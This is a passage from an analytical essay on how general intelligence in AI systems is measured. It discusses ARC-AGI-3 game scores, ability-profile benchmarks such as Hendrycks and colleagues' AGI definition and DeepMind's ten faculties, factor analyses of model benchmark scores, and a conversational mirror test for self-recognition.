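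The memory experiments are some evidence that models didn't simply know the games already. A player that already knew the rules should lose little by forgetting what it learned during play. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its memory features even at the lowest reasoning setting, but no more than 62.7% without them at any setting. Some of the difference must come from losing track of half-finished plans, which even an expert needs to remember. Still, a gap this large suggests the model was learning a good deal during play. It may have learned *how* to learn such games from similar ones in training, but the score can't measure how much.

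### Skill at one kind of puzzle

A system built specially for these games can do well without being good at anything else. The winner of a 2025 trial competition, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by searching efficiently. Tufa Labs won the much larger 2026 competition with 72.56%. Like Sanghi and Dowe's program, these results show that a score alone doesn't establish general ability. ARC Prize therefore keeps its official list for general-purpose models, and judging a system's general ability requires knowing what it was built for as well as how it scored.

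Even for those models, the games cover a limited range. Their rules involve no chance, every level has a definite end, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The player has to work out what counts as winning, but doesn't have to decide what is worth doing. OpenAI points to successes in commercial games, including a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data cutoff. This widens the evidence a little because it is a different kind of game, but as a sequel it is less unfamiliar than the games in ARC-AGI-3.

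ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tests in the series, which include ARC-AGI-3, as meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for such tasks will find a large gap at first, just as testing people only on mental arithmetic would put them far behind a pocket calculator. The March score of 0.5% therefore exaggerated how much less adaptable models were than people, and the November score of 100% shows that models have caught up on the tasks chosen to show that gap.

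## Tests that score abilities separately

A low score on an unfamiliar game doesn't show which ability the player lacked. OpenAI had to change the software around its model to find out that lost memory explained part of the poor early results on ARC-AGI-3. Some researchers therefore test attention, memory, perception, planning and induction one at a time and report a profile of scores. In effect, they replace the wide range of environments with a list of abilities an agent would need in them.

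### From letter series to a list of abilities

After developing the C-test, Hernández-Orallo suggested extending it to cognitive abilities other than induction. A computer would still generate the items, and a formula would still set their difficulty. For example, a tester could mix irrelevant letters into a series to test attention, or hide each letter after a second to test memory. If the rule behind the series stays the same, a drop in the score suggests a weakness in the ability being tested.

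Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to choose a class of tasks to represent it. Merging two classes gives a broader ability, and the class of all cognitive tasks corresponds to general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure applies at this most general level, while a profile describes narrower abilities.

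Psychologists derived a similar hierarchy from data, by working out which factors underlie people's scores on many different tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines more than a century of such analyses. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

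Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply this theory to machines. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their score has ten parts worth 10% each, and they published results for two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
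| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Three of the ten parts test memory. The working memory tests include repeating a short list, changing it step by step, and answering questions about a film of up to three hours. To test storage, the tester presents something new, such as a few fictional people with their jobs and hobbies, and asks about it in a separate session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The retrieval tests measure how quickly a system can list ideas, such as uses for a pencil, and how often it makes things up. For example, one question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

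Hendrycks and colleagues don't score attention separately. They describe on-the-spot reasoning as flexible control of attention, and working memory as keeping and updating information in active attention, so weak attention would lower both scores without being identified as the cause. Induction is worth 4% and is tested with Raven's matrices, given in both pictures and words. A system that reaches the 50th percentile of people gets half the marks, and one that reaches the 90th gets full marks, so an average person would get only half.

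Planning and adaptation are each worth 1% of the total score. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the subject has to find the new one. GPT-5 got no marks for this test, which is closer to the wide definition of intelligence than anything else in the scheme. A system could fail it and still score 99%.

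The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still lists the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though much stronger models have since appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as related to their adaptation test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, so the zero for adaptation is probably out of date for the leading models. The zero for storage may also be out of date, but success within a single game doesn't show whether a model would retain information two days later.

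The totals also depend on the weights. Without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where training on text helps most, GPT-5 would score 28 out of 70, or 40%, and GPT-4 would score 13%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones because they don't know how much each ability matters in a machine. They recommend reporting the score for each ability as well as the total. People grade many of the tasks by hand, so scores can depend on the grader as well as on the designers' choices, which makes the test less objective.

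### Comparing systems with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a different list of ten faculties. Shane Legg, whose earlier definition with Hutter left such abilities out, is a co-author. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning (including induction), metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

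Attention is a separate ability here, divided into capacity, control, and responsiveness to new stimuli. Control means staying on a task, ignoring distractions, and shifting focus when necessary. It can conflict with responsiveness. An agent that never looks away from one light ignores distractions well, but it will miss a warning light that starts flashing beside it.

Memory includes general facts, particular events, skills, and intentions, such as to buy milk on reaching the shop. It also includes forgetting information that is wrong or out of date. Burnell and colleagues don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. They ask only how much a system retains, for how long, and how accurately. They class working memory as an executive function, because it combines memory with attention and sometimes reasoning.

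Researchers give a system a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. They give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and then work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

One proposed milestone is to score above the human median on all ten faculties. This is harder than matching a typical person, because few people are above average at everything. If people's scores followed the usual bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would pass.

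Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for hypothetical systems, since many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. They find large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to build the missing tests. The competition covered these four faculties and executive functions, according to an entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026).

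### Rating what each task demands

Testers can also keep existing tasks and rate how much of each ability they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 rubrics for this purpose. *Scales++* (2025) builds on these rubrics and describes how the language model GPT-4o uses them to rate each task from 0 to 5 on each scale.

A system's ability on a scale then depends on how its success changes as the demand rises. Suppose a model usually succeeds on tasks up to level 5 for knowledge of natural science but only up to level 3 for attention. It will probably fail a question that needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 attention. An ordinary benchmark would record only a wrong answer in science, but the ratings show that attention is the likely cause. The ratings can also show that a benchmark meant to test reasoning mostly requires knowledge.

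As with the C-test, the difficulty of a task doesn't depend on how many people or machines fail it, so the scales remain usable as systems improve. But difficulty in the C-test is calculated from a formula, while these ratings come from a language model applying rubrics that people wrote. Another model, or a differently worded rubric, might produce different levels.

*Scales++* lists scales for "attention and scan" and for identifying relevant information, but none named after memory or planning. Five scales cover kinds of knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues would count as memory for facts, but a test of stored facts doesn't show whether a system can remember what happened an hour ago. The scales are therefore better suited to questions a system can answer immediately than to long tasks in an active environment.

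### Do human abilities separate in machines?

All three schemes rely partly on categories from research on people. In people, attention, memory and reasoning are closely related but distinguishable, which may not be true of machines. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for factors in the benchmark results of language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests.

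Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs of scores were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer then calculated the single combination of scores that captures the most variation between 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. It accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40–60% in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found a figure of 66% in a study of 591 models.

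Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which alone can produce a high correlation between abilities. Such a correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that machines have one general ability or that a profile is unnecessary. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same age, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, and new models score 20 points higher than old ones on both. In a sample that is half old and half new, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.8. As Krakauer notes, models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to raise their scores on known benchmarks.

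Krakauer therefore also analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that abilities became less correlated when developers trained models to reason at length, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give about 60% or slightly more.

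A strong general factor doesn't imply that each model is equally good at everything. Correlations show whether the models that are better at one thing are also better at another. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term storage, those scores wouldn't vary, so even a serious weakness there couldn't affect the result. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storage, a profile unlike that of any healthy educated adult. A machine can evidently have one ability and lack another even when the two go together in people, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

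A list of human abilities may not be the right one for machines. In the study of planning questions by Huang and colleagues, larger models were better at judging single steps but hardly better at judging what any sequence of steps could achieve. A single planning score would miss this difference. Machines also receive text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so Burnell and colleagues had to add a category of perception with no human equivalent. They expect future systems to develop further abilities that don't fit their list.

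### Can a task isolate one ability?

Most tasks need several abilities. To name a cartoon alien that it saw two days earlier, a system must recognise the picture, store the name and retrieve it. If it does each of these correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will give the right name only 51% of the time, and the tester can't tell from the score alone which ability failed. The tester can add controls, for example by asking for the name immediately as well as two days later. A system that answers correctly the first time but not the second must have lost the name or access to it, since it evidently recognised the alien.

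Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they test overlap, and some of their tasks show this. For instance, they use the Stroop task to measure how quickly a system names things and count the result towards memory retrieval, though psychologists usually treat it as a test of attention control.

Even a task that isolates an ability in people may not do so in a machine. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists worked out which items measure which abilities by testing only people. Reaction time, for example, is related to intelligence in people, but there is little reason to expect this in machines, where it may depend mostly on hardware. Repeating a short list, which is a useful test for people, is trivial for a computer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text on tests that used short lists. But in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that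 were almost perfect at first made more and more mistakes as they kept a running total over many turns.

Tools make it even harder to test one ability at a time. A system that can search the internet may answer a question about history without remembering anything. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools in their tests of storage because, they argue, a long text window or a search engine can hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. They would give people the same tools, and they admit that testing the whole system makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it. A model that keeps notes in a file could therefore score well for memory under Burnell's scheme and badly under Hendrycks's, so a profile is hard to interpret without knowing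 what counted as part of the system.

### Does a profile predict success in new environments?

If a profile is to substitute for the wide definition, it should help predict how well a system will do in environments outside the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports the most direct evidence. Its assessor, a program built using the paper's demand ratings, estimates whether a system will succeed at a particular task. The assessor predicted results well on tasks it had not seen, including tasks from new benchmarks. Evaluations based only on overall performance had been much less useful for predicting individual answers.

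This supports the idea that the scales capture something tasks share. But a new benchmark is a limited kind of new environment, because someone can read each question and rate its demands in advance. In an unfamiliar active environment, the demands may depend on what the agent does. For example, a player who explores a game at random has much more to remember than one who works out its rule early. Predicting success there would require rating different ways of playing as well as the game itself.

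Results from the ARC tests show that a single ability can be a poor predictor of success. Inkling 2 Small did very well on the passive puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which mainly require induction, but failed almost completely at the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A fuller profile that included exploration, planning and memory over many moves might have predicted this gap. Researchers could test this by publishing profiles and predictions for a group of models, then giving the models a new set of games and comparing the predictions with the results.

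Any such prediction also needs a rule for combining the abilities. If the chances of success multiply, as they did in Huang and colleagues' planning questions, an agent with 50% for memory and 50% for planning completes a task that needs both 25% of the time. An agent with 90% and 10% has the same average but succeeds only 9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They say a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. But their total adds the abilities up, so a strength can offset a weakness that would make the system fail in practice.

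Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how the ten faculties relate to real-world performance. They recommend testing a system on the work it will do before anyone relies on it, and using its profile to explain its failures. Using profiles to explain failures seems sensible, because developers who know that an agent failed because it forgot something know what to fix, even if nobody can yet predict from a profile how the agent will do somewhere new.

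### Recognising one's own replies

Oktar and colleagues considered the wide definition theoretically sound, but a full test, covering all forms of intelligence accurately and objectively, "nearly impossible". As a narrower milestone, they suggested testing whether a program in conversation can recognise its own replies.

The idea comes from the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. An experimenter marks an animal somewhere it can't see directly, such as the forehead, and gives it a mirror. If the animal touches the mark while looking at its reflection, this suggests that it recognises itself. Animals that have passed include great apes, dolphins, elephants and magpies.

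In the text version, a program exchanges messages under four conditions. It talks first to a different program and then to a copy of itself. Next, the tester sends each of its messages back to it, like a mirror. The program has to notice these changes without being told. In the last condition, it would learn to send its output back to itself on purpose, which Oktar and colleagues compare to an inner voice.

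It can be impossible for a program to tell a copy of itself from a mirror by the messages alone. If two identical programs start together and neither acts at random, they will send the same messages forever, just as a mirror would. Random choices make the two easier to tell apart. If a program chooses between two equally likely replies in each round, a mirror will match it every time, but a copy that chooses independently will match it for 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts.

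A program that passed the mirror stage without special preparation would have to remember what it had said, compare it with what came back, and infer that its own actions caused its observations. This would be a small but real example of adaptation to an active environment. Oktar and colleagues mention a robot that recognised its own movements using only a statistical match between its motor commands and its camera images. The researchers who built it suggested that the mirror test might measure only the ability to adapt to a new kind of visual feedback.

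Passing would show very little about the range of environments a program can handle. A few lines of code that compare each incoming message with the last outgoing one and report a match would pass the mirror stage but do nothing else. Oktar and colleagues exclude programs that someone has prepared in this way, but the tester can't detect such preparation from the conversation. As with Block's machine, the tester has to know how the program works or where its ability came from. The test is therefore less self-contained than they claim, even though it needs no human judge to compare the program with a person.

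They also suggest that passing could lead to self-awareness or an inner voice, but they report no experiment. Detecting an echo requires a record of one's messages, which a program can keep without being aware of itself. Failure would be just as hard to interpret. Gorillas did badly in the original test partly because they treat eye contact as a threat and avoid looking at the face in the mirror. Similarly, a language model trained to be helpful might detect that someone was repeating its words but politely continue the conversation.
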